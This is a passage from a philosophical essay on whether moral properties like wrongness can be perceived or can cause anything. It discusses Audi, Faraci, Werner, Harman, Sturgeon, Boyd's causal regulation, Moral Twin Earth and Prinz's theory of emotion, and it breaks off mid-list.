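The Internet Encyclopedia makes a related point about pine trees. A pine's colours and shapes are enough to cause a viewer's experience of it, so the property of being a pine seems to play no further causal role. If this meant that nobody could see that a tree is a pine, the causal objection would rule out far more than moral perception.

Audi's other main comparison is with anger. When a guest turns red and starts shouting, we see his anger by seeing its effects. We see wrongness by seeing its grounds instead, but Audi asks why perception should be limited to effects. We can know about a thing either from its effects or from causes that guarantee it, but it is less clear that we can perceive it in both ways. Someone who sees a burning fuse may know that there will be an explosion, but she does not yet see the explosion. Audi therefore has to say that the wrongness of an act is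 more closely related to its grounds than an explosion is to a fuse, and he does, since he thinks that grounds such as a violent stabbing partly constitute the wrong. But the closer this relation is, the harder it is to tell whether the onlooker's experience represents the wrongness or only the stabbing.

### Dancy's objection about outrage

Jonathan Dancy raised this problem in a 2010 reply to an earlier paper by Audi. Audi needs a perceptual state with moral content. Dancy argues that adding the feeling of outrage to a perception of the facts that make an act wrong does not seem to produce such content. If someone feels cold while she watches a stabbing, her feeling of cold does not represent anything about the stabbing, and it is unclear why her outrage should be different.

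Audi answers that, in one sense, her perception already represents the wrongdoing, because it represents facts that entail that the act is wrong. He thinks Dancy asks too much if he requires a content that she must believe or have concepts for. A small child who does not yet have any concept of injustice might still be disturbed to see a nurse give medicine to a shivering boy but not to a girl with the same fever. Audi also says that Dancy has misunderstood how the sense of injustice relates to the perception. In Audi's view, it is integrated with the perception, not merely added to it, in a way that reflects how the injustice depends on the unequal treatment.

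The claim that representing the grounds is a way of representing the wrong is too broad, because it implies that the dog who sees the stabbing also represents the wrongdoing, and Audi denies that the dog has a moral perception. So the felt sense must be what makes a perception moral. But its integration with the perception of unequal treatment does not show that it represents injustice. It could be a strong reaction that represents only the unequal treatment, or nothing.

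Mistakes make it harder to explain how experience gets its moral content. Audi allows that an observer might see two friends having a vigorous exchange they had planned and misperceive it as intimidation. No one is being intimidated, so the moral part of her experience cannot get its content from an intimidation in front of her. If she is mistaken, her experience must already be able to represent intimidation or wrongdoing when neither is there.

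### McGrath on learning from particular cases

Sarah McGrath takes moral perception seriously because of the evidence we use in ethics. In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, McGrath (2025) points out that the "cases" philosophers discuss are usually types of case, such as killing one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, so judgements about them are still fairly general. But we also seem to know things about particular people and events without inferring them, and this knowledge can correct our general views. Someone who has always thought a certain kind of behaviour unobjectionable may discover that it is wrong by witnessing it once. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia, McGrath says that singular judgements of this kind form a significant part of our most fundamental evidence in moral theorising. If we do not infer them, we need to know what justifies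 them, and perception is an obvious candidate.

McGrath thinks that we sometimes gain moral knowledge by perception. Her best-known example, from 2004, is Alice, who believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. Alice gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. She does not reach this belief by applying a principle to facts about them, such as that they are monogamous or considerate, because her principles would still condemn them.

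In her more recent paper, McGrath asks what kind of mental state could do this. By "experience" she means states that represent the world as being a certain way, rather than experience such as years of teaching. She proposes that a moral experience presents morally significant features in a privileged way, and that the best candidates are perceptual states with "an affective assist", in which a person's feelings help her perception to present these features. This is similar to Audi's view, but the phrase "morally significant features" could cover the tenderness between Bob and Chuck as well as the permissibility of their relationship. If Alice's experience presents only the tenderness, it represents a ground of the permissibility, and the thought that the relationship is permissible comes later.

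McGrath also concludes that whether moral experience exists is independent of whether moral facts explain anything. If Peter Railton is right that social unrest is evidence of injustice, an ordinary observation of unrest can confirm a moral belief, but it does not follow that anyone who observes the unrest has a moral experience. Harman, by contrast, denied that ordinary observations could confirm moral principles, but he allowed that someone with a moral outlook can perceive that an act is wrong.

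Harman grants that people make moral observations, so a defender of moral experience does not have to show that injustice causes riots. This does not answer the causal objection, however, because Harman counts any opinion that results directly from perception as an observation. By that standard, a man with a cruel moral outlook could observe that burning a cat is fine. Granting moral observations in this sense is therefore much weaker than granting that we perceive wrongness itself.

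### Werner on what perception can reach

Werner has argued for moral perception by comparing two people who see the burning cat. One is an ordinary onlooker. The other, whom he calls Pathos, understands other minds perfectly well but lacks affective empathy, so he does not respond emotionally to what others feel. Both realise that the cat is suffering, but their experiences almost certainly differ. Because Pathos understands other minds, the difference cannot be that he fails to notice the suffering. According to *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (Faraci 2015), Werner thinks the best explanation is that only the onlooker's experience represents a moral property.

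But the whole difference may be that the onlooker has an emotional response that Pathos, by design, lacks. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, defends a view of this kind by distinguishing a perceptual experience from the overall experience it belongs to. Someone who hears strange noises in a dark forest may feel frightened, and her fear is part of her overall experience but not part of what she hears. Similarly, the burning can strike the onlooker as wrong, and this can affect how her overall experience feels, even if the wrongness is not part of what she sees.

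Väyrynen thinks such cases usually involve an implicit inference or some other transition in thought, made very fast by training and habit. We might say that a physicist "sees" a proton when she sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, but it does not follow that protons are visible. He considers this explanation simpler than one that adds moral properties to the contents of perception. It is compatible with Audi's theory in one respect, since Audi claims only that we perceive moral properties by perceiving their grounds. Väyrynen also accepts that the onlooker *represents* the burning as wrong. He disagrees with Werner about which part of her mind does so, but neither answer explains how any part of it could represent wrongness.

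Jonna Vance and Werner propose, more modestly, that our perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant properties. This would explain why the onlooker notices the cat before she notices the lamp posts. Hutton, in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, agrees that such attention has some important roles but argues that it cannot do everything philosophers wanted moral perception to do. Such attention is also of limited use in explaining content, because attention can be drawn to a cat's suffering without representing it as bad.

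Even if we can perceive moral properties, it is unclear which ones. Werner (2019) proposes a test in *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?* Suppose a cat is lying on a mat a hundred miles away, and a light flashes whenever it is there. Someone who sees the light may know where the cat is, but she is not visually aware of the cat. Her experience could have been the same without the cat, but that can't be why she is unaware of it. The same is true when she sees a cat right in front of her, since a good enough model of a cat would look the same.

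Werner's solution depends on the idea of a perceptual field, which consists of the objects and properties that affect a person's senses through a normal causal chain and contribute to what her experience is like. He calls his test Counterfactual Strengthening. A person is perceptually aware of a property only if there is no set of facts that meets all three of these conditions:

- The facts are outside her perceptual field.
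- If they had not obtained, the property might have been absent.
- If they had been different, her experience would have been exactly the same.

The test considers only the nearest situation in which the facts are different, so the mere possibility of a model cat does not affect the result. When someone looks at a street in Chicago, the green she sees passes the test, because no change to facts outside her visual field could remove it without changing her experience. The property of being in Chicago fails, because facts about Chicago could have been different while the street looked the same.

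Suppose Nikki sees some children setting fire to a cat. According to Werner, she cannot be perceptually aware that this is wrong. The children might have been reliably told that thousands of people will die unless they do it, which could mean that the burning is not wrong without changing what Nikki sees. But the badness of the cat's pain passes the test. If Nikki can be aware of the pain at all, no fact outside her field could remove it without changing how the cat looks or sounds to her, and the pain is bad even if there is a good enough reason to cause it.

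Werner generalises from this example using two distinctions. He distinguishes evaluative properties in a narrow sense, such as goodness and badness, from deontic properties, such as wrongness and being a reason to act. He also distinguishes properties that hold all things considered from *pro tanto* properties, which count for or against something but can be outweighed. Whether an act is wrong all things considered depends on whether anything anywhere outweighs the case against it, and no perceptual field is large enough to include everything that might. Pro tanto badness depends only on its own grounds, which we can sometimes perceive.

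The facts that ground a value are not always in view. If income inequality is bad, its grounds are spread over a whole country and nobody can see them all at once. Reasons to act are also complicated, because they depend on what people can do. Someone who sees a child drowning in a distant pool, and a stranger reading a magazine beside it, may be unable to tell whether the stranger can swim. Werner allows that we can perceive some of these reasons. He also notes that a moral absolutist, who thinks that killing is wrong in any circumstances, could reject his conclusion about wrongness.

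The test creates a problem for Audi, whose examples are mostly of wrongdoing and injustice. One of his examples of a visible wrong is a violent stabbing in non-threatening circumstances, but someone watching may not be able to see whether the victim had threatened anyone. Audi can reply that perception does not need a conclusive guarantee, or that we see only that the act is wrong other things being equal. The second reply would bring him close to Werner.

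An inert property can pass Werner's test, because the test requires only that nothing outside Nikki's field could remove the badness without her noticing, not that the badness itself affect her. But Werner presents passing the test as necessary for perceptual awareness, not sufficient. He leaves the causal objection to others, including McBrayer, and restricts his argument to views on which pro tanto properties depend only on the intrinsic features of their grounds. He thinks non-naturalists can accept such views even if they take value to be abstract.

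### Crow and Faraci on prior moral knowledge

David Faraci and Daniel Crow both argue that moral perception depends on something that perception cannot provide. Faraci begins with Norm, who is in a car with Vera when a bus cuts them off. Norm sees her scowl and perceives that she is angry. He is not telepathic, so his perception of her anger depends on his experience of her behaviour. If Vera were only acting, he would still perceive anger. Faraci concludes that Norm can know she is angry only if he already knows that scowls like this one indicate anger.

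Faraci then applies the same reasoning to the burning cat. If someone replaced the scene with a convincing fake, using an animatronic cat and holographic fire, nothing wrong would be happening, but the onlooker would still have her experience of wrongness. Likewise, Alice would have changed her mind about Bob and Chuck even if they had been two heterosexual actors preparing for a play. According to Faraci, the best explanation is that these moral experiences depend on non-moral ones. They can give us knowledge only if we already know a "bridge principle" that connects the two, such as that burning a cat is wrong.

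Faraci argues that we could not have learned all such principles by perception. To learn from experience that a certain smell in the air means rain, a person has to notice the smell and the rain separately and find that they go together. To learn in this way that burning cats is wrong, she would have to perceive both the burning and the wrongness and find that they go together. But perceiving the wrongness already requires a bridge principle, perhaps that causing suffering is wrong, and she would need to have learned that principle somehow too. So at some point she must rely on moral knowledge that does not come from perception.

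Faraci allows for an exception to the need for a bridging principle. When Vera sees the bus, she does not seem to need a principle connecting certain shapes and colours with buses, because her experience of those shapes and colours may *be* her experience of a bus. If an experience of suffering could also be an experience of wrongness, no principle would be needed to connect them. But Faraci thinks Werner's own example counts against this. Pathos sees that the cat is suffering without experiencing wrongness, so the two experiences must be different.

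Crow reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the moral part of the experience arises. If the onlooker infers that the burning is wrong, she needs a bridge principle as a premise. If instead she recognises the burning as wrong by matching it with a stored memory, as a park ranger recognises a maple, then either the memory already represents wrongness or she again has to infer that the burning is wrong.

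The remaining option is Audi's view that the experience itself represents the wrongness. Crow suspects that this experience is really an intuition of the kind that rationalists believe in. In his example, a philosopher watches a man called Jones read the correct time from a stopped clock. She can "see" that Jones does not know what time it is, but this is an intuition about knowledge prompted by what she perceives, not something she literally sees. The sense of wrongness resembles such an intuition because it is faint compared with an experience of red and always depends on perceiving other things.

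Crow also thinks that McBrayer's indirect link leaves the reliability of moral perception unexplained. When someone sees or touches a tomato, her perceptual system works rather like a photocopier, since the roundness that affects her senses is also what her experience represents. Wrongness does not affect her senses, so her system must add it to what her experience represents, by following a bridge principle that she need not believe. If her system followed the principle that torturing babies is right, her experience would represent the torture as right, even though it would be just as wrong and she would have the same causal contact with it. The causal link with the grounds therefore cannot explain why her system follows the true principle and not the false one.

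Defenders of moral perception can reply that ordinary perception also goes beyond what reaches the senses. A tomato looks as if it has a back, although only its front reflects light into our eyes. Crow accepts the comparison but thinks defenders still have to explain why we are reliable in the moral case. With tomatoes, part of the explanation may be that we can turn them round and look, but we cannot check an act's wrongness that way.

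Werner replied to Faraci in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018), which distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "background knowledge". In the strong sense, the perceiver must believe that one thing indicates the other. Werner thinks that perception does not require this. He can easily tell the sound of a piano from that of an acoustic guitar, but he cannot say which qualities of tone and timbre he relies on, and he has no beliefs about them. His auditory system contains information that he cannot access and that takes it reliably from those qualities to the instrument. In the weak sense, such information counts as background knowledge, but it could come from perception. For example, we presumably learned to recognise chairs through a long process in which the world confirmed some perceptions and undermined others. Werner suggests that moral perception might use our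 emotional capacity to represent things as attractive or aversive.

Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, grants nearly all of this but denies that it solves the problem. He compares Sam, who believes that burning cats is wrong and infers that this burning is wrong, with Diane, who simply experiences it as wrong because of how her perceptual system works. Suppose that Sam has his general belief merely because of his culture, and that this prevents him from knowing that the burning is wrong. If Diane's culture shaped her perceptual system in the same way, she does not know it either. The bridge principle is no more reliable when it is built into a perceptual system than when it is held as a belief.

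Faraci also thinks chairs are a misleading example. An object that fits our concept of a chair is more or less guaranteed to be a chair, so we may only need to apply the concept consistently to recognise chairs reliably. Recognising water as H2O takes more than that, but a scientist could learn to do it by examining water with an electron microscope. Diane's perceptual system has no comparable way of examining an act for wrongness, since every experience of wrongness it could learn from would depend on a further bridge principle. As for emotions, philosophers have often cited the emotional origins of moral judgements as a reason to distrust them.

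Faraci concludes that moral perception leaves moral realists no better off than intuition would, though this response does not show that moral perception is impossible. Naturalists who think that "wrong" can be defined in natural terms may be able to explain why either is reliable, but that is because of their definition. Crow similarly argues that if natural selection gave us a perceptual system that follows true moral principles, it could equally have given us a tendency to find those principles intuitive.

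### What makes a response a sense of wrongness

Crow and Faraci ask whether the onlooker's response is reliable. In doing so, they take for granted what the response represents, as Lenman does in his objection to Enoch. If Diane's experience represents the burning only as causing pain, it is very reliable, and its reliability is not mysterious. Its reliability is mysterious only if the experience represents a non-natural property, so we first need to know what would make it represent one.

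None of the accounts of moral perception answers this by pointing to the grounds. Audi's example of Rosaria shows why. Her colour and shape would fit an identical twin equally well, as the photograph of Judy would. Audi's thought is about Rosaria because he has met her, talked to her and heard about her. He already has a way of thinking about her, and her appearance triggers it. If wrongness is inert, the onlooker has never had any such dealings with it. The burning can trigger her thought of wrongness, but it cannot explain why that thought is about wrongness and not about burning or pain.

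Passing Werner's test does not help either. He points out that a man in his picture of a street might be Philip White, a yo-yo champion. Anyone looking at the street would then have White in their perceptual field, but someone who had never heard of him would probably not be aware of him as Philip White. Similarly, badness may be present wherever Nikki sees an animal in pain, yet Nikki might have no way of representing it.

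A more promising answer is that the perceiver's sensibility supplies the content. Audi describes a toddler who sees a babysitter slap her brother and make him cry. The toddler is upset in a way she would not be if he had stubbed his toe and cried just as hard. Her distress is a response to more than his pain, and Audi thinks it might develop into a sense that some things should not be done. As she grows up, the same response might lead her to object when others hurt people and to feel guilty when she does. Perhaps a state represents wrongness because it plays this role in a person's life, whatever acts trigger it. This view would also allow the man who objects to mowing on Sundays to disagree with his neighbour, which the simple causal theory did not.

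The effects of reading also suggest that sensibility matters more than perception here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Hutton has argued that someone who reads a book depicting the brutalities of slavery may respond emotionally and come to a justified belief that slavery is wrong. She has seen only words on a page, so if her thought is about the same wrongness that a witness would have in mind, it does not get that content from her seeing the facts that ground that wrongness.

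It is unclear, though, whether a sensibility could connect anyone with a non-natural property. The toddler's response might represent harm that one person does to another, which is a natural property, or it might only dispose her to protest. A non-naturalist has to explain why objecting and feeling guilty should make her thoughts be about wrongness itself, and Werner's theory of reference is meant to explain this without a causal link.

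## The view that value does have effects

If wrongness affected what happens, a causal theory of content could appeal to those effects, and we would not need to explain how a thought could be about a property that had never affected the thinker. Most philosophers who think that value has effects are naturalists, who identify wrongness with a property that scientists could study, but a few are non-naturalists. Both groups have to answer Harman, who argued that moral facts explain nothing that we observe.

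### Harman and Sturgeon on moral explanation

In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Harman compares the person who sees the hoodlums burning the cat with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judge immediately, and both rely on background views. The physicist's judgement is evidence for his theory because the best explanation of why he made it includes a proton that caused the trail. If his training explained the judgement equally well, the judgement would not be evidence for protons. Harman thinks that the burning and the onlooker's moral upbringing are enough to explain her judgement, and that whether burning a cat really is wrong seems irrelevant to the explanation.

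Harman considers a possible exception, in which the hoodlums burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. The wrongness would then seem to explain what they do and therefore what the onlooker sees. He replies that their belief that it is wrong explains the act. He also thinks ethics is in a worse position than mathematics. Nobody is in causal contact with the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, and nobody seems to need purely moral assumptions to explain observations.

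Harman's argument was about evidence, but it also matters for content. If wrongness plays no part in explaining why anyone thinks something is wrong, then on a causal theory the thought cannot be about wrongness.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts explain a great deal. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, he thinks they explain both people's actions and their moral beliefs. In his best-known example, Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain his actions. According to a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Sturgeon tests whether a moral fact is relevant by asking whether the same thing would have happened without it. Without this depravity, Hitler would never have begun the genocide, and nobody would have judged him depraved.

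The onlooker's judgement also passes this test. Wrongness supervenes on ordinary facts, so if the burning had not been wrong, some ordinary fact would have been different too. Perhaps the cat would have been a stuffed toy, and then she might not have condemned anything. Harman might want us to imagine that she would still have condemned the burning if it had been exactly the same but not wrong, but supervenience makes that case impossible.

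But an inert property could also pass the test. Suppose a branch falls on a walker on a sunny day. If the branch's shadow had not crossed the path, the branch would not have hit him, but the shadow did not injure him. Similarly, Hitler's depravity might accompany the hatred and ruthlessness that caused his actions without helping to cause them. In *Moral explanation*, Majors (2007) discusses the limits of Sturgeon's test but still argues that moral properties are indispensable to explanation. He also thinks that non-naturalists should remain open to the possibility that these properties have a causal role.

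### The argument from moral causation

Sturgeon thought that the apparent effects of goodness were the most compelling reason to be a naturalist. Baysan (2024), in *Arguing About Moral Causation*, discusses this argument using a British scandal. Over two decades, the Post Office pursued hundreds of its branch managers for theft, fraud and false accounting. The accusations were baseless and resulted from faults in its accounting software, which senior managers had chosen to ignore. When a television series made the story widely known, there was public outrage. It seems natural to say that the injustice caused the outrage, and the argument generalises from such cases:

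1. Moral properties play causal roles in the natural world.
2. Any property that plays a causal role in the natural world is a natural property.
3. Therefore, moral properties are natural properties.

A non-naturalist can accept the first premise and deny the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* notes that some philosophers define natural properties by their causal or explanatory power. On that definition the second premise is true, but the conclusion is then compatible with irreducible value.

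Sturgeon had a more substantial reason for the second premise, an argument he modelled on one about the mind. Baysan reconstructs it from three principles. The first is that every natural event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient natural cause at that time. The second is that an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as a man's death is when two members of a firing squad shoot him at once. The third is that there is no systematic overdetermination. If the injustice caused the outrage, it must be identical with some part of the outrage's sufficient natural cause, which was presumably the prosecutions and the television series. Otherwise, every case of moral causation would involve overdetermination, which the third principle rules out.

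Baysan objects that this reasoning proves too much. Naturalists usually also think that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient *physical* cause. By the same reasoning, only physical properties could have physical effects. But even most naturalists deny that injustice is a physical property, and might identify it with a psychological or social property. The principles that support the second premise therefore undermine the first.

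Naturalists can avoid this result by using supervenience. Each member of the firing squad could have fired without the other, so we can ask what would have happened if only one of them had. But the Post Office could not have behaved exactly as it did, in exactly the same circumstances, without injustice, so we cannot ask what would have happened in that case. The behaviour and the injustice are therefore not two independent causes, and one need not exclude the other.

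Many non-naturalists accept supervenience and can give the same reply, which is a difficulty for Sturgeon. They may find it less convincing, since they think that injustice and its grounds are distinct properties with a necessary connection between them, while naturalists can explain the connection by identifying the two. But a naturalist using the second premise against them needs a new reason to believe it. Baysan adds that supervenience does not establish the first premise either, because value could supervene on ordinary facts and still be inert.

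### Oddie on irreducible value with effects

In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), Oddie accepts that value has effects and denies that it can be reduced to anything else. He explains how it affects us by treating desires as experiences of value. If a tired woman wants to rest, rest seems good to her, much as a rose might look red to her. When things go well, the goodness of rest is part of what causes her desire, and the desire gives her a reason to believe that rest is good. Chappell (2007), in a review of the book, explains that Oddie allows desires to be mistaken, as perceptions can be. Oddie also thinks that desires depend on a person's perspective. Two people can want different things without either being defective, just as the same building can look different to them from different places.

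Chappell doubts that desire and the experience of value are so closely related. Iago sees that Othello is good and hates him for it, and Milton's Satan seems to want what he experiences as evil. Even if Oddie is right about desire, his view does not explain why desires represent only goodness when people also want cigarettes and revenge. A causal theorist would still face the disjunction problem of separating these causes of desire from goodness.

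Oddie must also explain how goodness could cause anything if its grounds already do all the causing. If rest restores the woman's strength, that seems enough to explain why she wants it. He borrows his answer from Stephen Yablo's work on the mind. Red is a "determinable", and crimson is one of its "determinates", meaning a more specific way of being red. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it does not follow that its being red was irrelevant. If the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet dot too, red seems to be the property that mattered. Yablo suggests that a thought can be related to a brain state as red is to crimson, and Oddie suggests the same about value and its grounds.

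*Can determinable properties earn their keep?* sets out a related proposal by Sydney Shoemaker, on which a determinable's causal powers are some of the powers of each of its determinates. For example, anything with a mass of exactly 2.5 grams can do whatever having mass enables a thing to do, and more. If value were related to its grounds in this way, its effects would be among the effects of its grounds, so the two would not compete.

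The comparison has two weaknesses. First, nothing can be crimson without being red, but an act can be a lie without being wrong, as when a poker player bluffs. So lying is not a determinate of wrongness, and Oddie would need a determinate that includes everything else about the situation that bears on whether the lie is wrong. Second, red explains the pigeon's pecking only because the pigeon responds to shades of red in general, whereas people respond to some wrongs and ignore others. Wrongness is plausibly the cause of a woman's outrage if other kinds of wrong would also have outraged her. If she objects to cruelty but cares nothing about fraud, her outrage seems to be a response to cruelty rather than to wrongness.

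It also matters whether the various grounds of a value have enough in common to form one property. Oddie tests this by arranging possible cases by similarity. If two punishments are just, and every case on a line between them is also just, the concept of justice picks out a genuine property. Chappell objects that there are so many lines of similarity that almost any concept would pass. A stricter test might require large regions without gaps, but it would have to specify how large.

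### Explanation without causal efficacy

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can explain an event without causing it. Suppose that water is boiling in a sealed glass jar and the jar cracks. Particular molecules caused the crack by striking the glass hard enough to break it. But the boiling also explains the crack, because it ensured that some molecules or other would strike the glass that hard. Jackson and Pettit call this a "program explanation". Similarly, the injustice of the Post Office's conduct might explain the outrage because it guaranteed that the Post Office did something or other that would outrage people, even though the particular lies and prosecutions caused the outrage.

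Alexander Miller considered this as an answer to Harman and rejected it, arguing that someone who knew everything would not need moral explanations of this kind. *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007) defends the answer. Someone who knew only the path of every molecule in the jar might still not understand why the jar would have cracked even if the molecules that broke the glass had not hit it. The fact that the water was boiling explains this.

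Whether this would satisfy a causal theory of content depends on how strictly the theory uses "cause". On a strict theory, such as Neander's, a property must itself affect the system that produces the state, so merely guaranteeing the presence of some cause is not enough. But the strict theory may exclude too much, since being a dog might only guarantee the shape and colour that affect our eyes. A causal theorist who accepted Jackson and Pettit's account would then have to relax this requirement or deny that anyone thinks about dogs.

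If she relaxes it, inertness alone no longer prevents us from thinking about wrongness. But wrongness would still have to guarantee the presence of something that makes the person think "wrong". It guarantees that an act has some wrong-making feature, but perhaps not one that the person notices or cares about. If someone responded to every such feature, wrongness might meet the condition. But so would the long disjunctive property of having at least one of those features, and the condition gives no reason to say that they are thinking about wrongness rather than that property.

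Baysan suggests another way for value to explain things. Because the Post Office treated its managers unjustly, outrage is a fitting response, and the Post Office now owes them compensation. If it had done nothing wrong, paying them might have been generous but would not have been obligatory. Ryan Stringer, whom Baysan cites, counts this as causation, because the earlier wrong makes a difference to the later act. Baysan attributes the difference to the moral principle that those who wrongfully harm others ought to compensate them. Non-naturalists can accept that principle without thinking that value has effects. But an explanation of why outrage is fitting does not explain why anyone feels it, so a causal theory of content cannot use it.

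### Boyd on causal regulation

Richard Boyd's 1988 theory is the best-known attempt at a causal account of how moral words refer. Roughly, a term refers to a property if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using the term approximately true of that property. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* puts the idea more simply as our beliefs becoming truer of the property because we interact with it.

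Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, and the enjoyment of art. To test this, we assume that "good" refers to the cluster and ask whether experience tends to correct what people call good. Suppose parents think harsh discipline is good for children, then see what it does to them and change their minds. Their use of "good" now better matches what children need. According to Hambly and Yeo's *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Boyd thinks we can observe this tendency in how our concept of the good has changed with new evidence about human needs.

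This is a considerable improvement on the simple causal theory. The parents' earlier mistakes do not become part of what "good" refers to, because reference depends on which property their beliefs become more accurate about. Boyd also requires that some people be fairly good at finding out about the property. They need not be nearly perfect, so a community can be wrong about a great deal and still refer to goodness. However, the test can be applied only if the other words in each sentence already have meanings. For example, we cannot tell whether "harsh discipline is good" is true of the cluster unless "harsh discipline" already refers to something.

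### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons based the standard objection to Boyd on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. People there call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, so if they say "This is water" about a glass of XYZ and we say "This is not water", we are not contradicting them.

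Horgan and Timmons then imagine Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" much as we do. They use it to recommend actions, they are usually inclined to do what they call "right", and they feel guilty when they do what they call "wrong". But a different natural property regulates their use of the word. Perhaps our use responds to whether an act has the best consequences, and theirs to whether it conforms to certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the two words then refer to different properties. If we call a lie "right" because it saves a life, and they say it is not "right", both statements could be true. Yet we seem to disagree with them about whether to tell the lie. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation does not determine what moral words mean.

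Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, replies that the story leaves out what explains the difference between the two communities, and that whether they disagree depends on this explanation. Once we fill it in, he argues, we may find that the Twin Earthers are not making moral judgements, or that they agree with us after all. For example, their rules might differ from ours only because their circumstances do. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) also argues that the example loses its force when fully described. It adds that a naturalist about moral judgements could treat the final "ought" before action as expressing an attitude. The two communities could then conflict over what to do even if their moral words referred to different properties.

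*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives another reply, which uses Boyd's requirement that people be able to find out about the property a word refers to. As Golub explains in *Normative reference as a normative question*, if the two communities agree about most particular acts, and most of these judgements are true, both words may refer to the one property that both communities are good at detecting. Golub objects that this does not help with more radical disagreement. He describes a community whose morality is about preserving honour and eliminating impurity. If a Kantian theory of duty is correct, the community's members are not good at detecting wrongness, so Boyd has to say that they are talking about something else or nothing. Golub also thinks that we cannot tell which community is good at detecting wrongness without making moral judgements ourselves, whereas Boyd hoped that alien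 linguists with no moral commitments could discover what "good" refers to.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, accepts that we need moral theory, rather than science, to decide which institutions count as just. By contrast, we let chemists tell us which samples count as the same kind of stuff as our water. He therefore proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds, which are kinds that the best moral theory would recognise as significant. Some people judge institutions by how happy they make people, and others by how equally they distribute goods. Both groups can be talking about justice if their standards developed in response to just institutions. Similarly, "good" on Moral Twin Earth can refer to goodness if good things regulate its use, even if good things there have different natural properties from good things here.

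Sayre-McCord's proposal should interest non-naturalists, since he means it to be neutral about naturalism. He says that we interact causally only with instances of a kind, not with the kind itself. A just institution affects people whether or not its justice does. But then causes only partly determine what the word "justice" refers to, because just institutions are also instances of many other kinds, such as institutions with written rules. On his proposal, the word picks out justice because people use it to refer to a *morally significant* kind. A theory of content still has to explain how people came to have the idea of moral significance, which the proposal seems to presuppose.

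Critics of Boyd may not need to rely on disagreement. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* describes a man, Simon, who unknowingly moves between Earth and a planet where a different property regulates "ought". A causal theory seems to imply that he has two concepts he cannot tell apart. If he combined a thought from each planet in a single argument, he could commit a fallacy that he could not discover by reflection. The same happens with "water" on Putnam's Twin Earth, so a causal theorist could accept this result in both cases. But it is harder to accept that Simon has changed the subject when he still uses "ought" to settle what to do.

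### Too many natural properties

Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, argues that causal regulation would not give "good" a definite reference even if there were no Moral Twin Earth. Suppose friendship regulates the word through other events. One friendship leads someone to say "good" through a smile, another through a letter, and a third through a shared meal. We can then construct the property of being a smile in the first case, a letter in the second or a meal in the third. Something with this property is present in every causal chain, just as friendship is. We could construct countless other such properties from earlier or later links, and Suikkanen thinks a causal theory cannot exclude them.

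Boyd's theory may exclude this example, because people call the friendship good and not the letter. But we could construct a similar property from features of the friendships themselves, such as loyalty in one and laughter in another. Boyd could answer that friendship explains our use of "good" better than such a list does. Suikkanen replies that friendship explains more only because it is a more genuine similarity between things, and this adds something non-causal to the theory. He thinks non-naturalists can use the same addition. The problem arises equally for "water", so it gives no reason to think moral words are worse off than others. But it does mean that naturalists cannot claim to explain reference by causes alone.

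### What naturalists gain and what critics think they lose

If naturalists can solve that general problem, they can explain thoughts about goodness the same way as thoughts about water. Human needs affect people, people notice when those needs go unmet, and their beliefs about goodness improve. Some naturalists treat feelings similarly, as representing bodily harm or biological fitness.

Critics think this account omits what makes a moral thought moral. Hambly and Yeo point out that when we call an act right, we represent it as worth choosing and as deserving approval. Judging that it maximises happiness is different, even if all and only right acts maximise happiness. Suppose linguists discovered that the satisfaction of desires regulates our use of "right". Boyd's theory would then imply that an act is right if and only if it satisfies desires in the relevant way. Few people would accept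 this without first asking whether satisfying desires is what matters morally. Hambly and Yeo do not think this refutes Boyd's theory, but they argue that we cannot use the theory to find out which acts are right.

Naturalists can reply, as they did to Moore, that the difference lies in the concept, not the property. As Golub explains, they can say that normative concepts have a special role in guiding action. On this view, a man who saw that his cruelty frustrated other people's needs but did not care might already be representing the property we call wrongness. He would lack only our way of thinking about it. Non-naturalists will say that he has missed the further fact that he ought to stop.

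## The view that feelings represent harm or fitness

Boyd's theory explains what words refer to, but an animal with no words can still find things unpleasant. If its unpleasant feelings represent something about its situation, such as danger or injury, then perhaps some states represent value in a way that naturalists can explain. This would be value *for an organism*. A ten-metre fall is dangerous for a horse because it is likely to injure the horse, but it is not dangerous for an ant. Danger of this kind has causes and effects, so it can satisfy a causal theory of content. It is less clear whether people mean this kind of danger when they call things bad.

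### Prinz on fear and danger

The best-known theory of this kind comes from Jesse Prinz's *Gut Reactions* (2004). Suppose a hiker sees a snake on the path. Most people would say that her heart races because she is afraid. Prinz follows William James in reversing this order. As Pineda (2015), in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*, explains, Prinz thinks that bodily changes come first and cause the emotion. The hiker's fear then comes to represent danger in four steps:

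1. The sight of the snake makes her heart race and her muscles tense.
2. She perceives these changes in her body, and this perception is her fear.
3. Her fear *registers* the bodily changes, because they reliably cause it.
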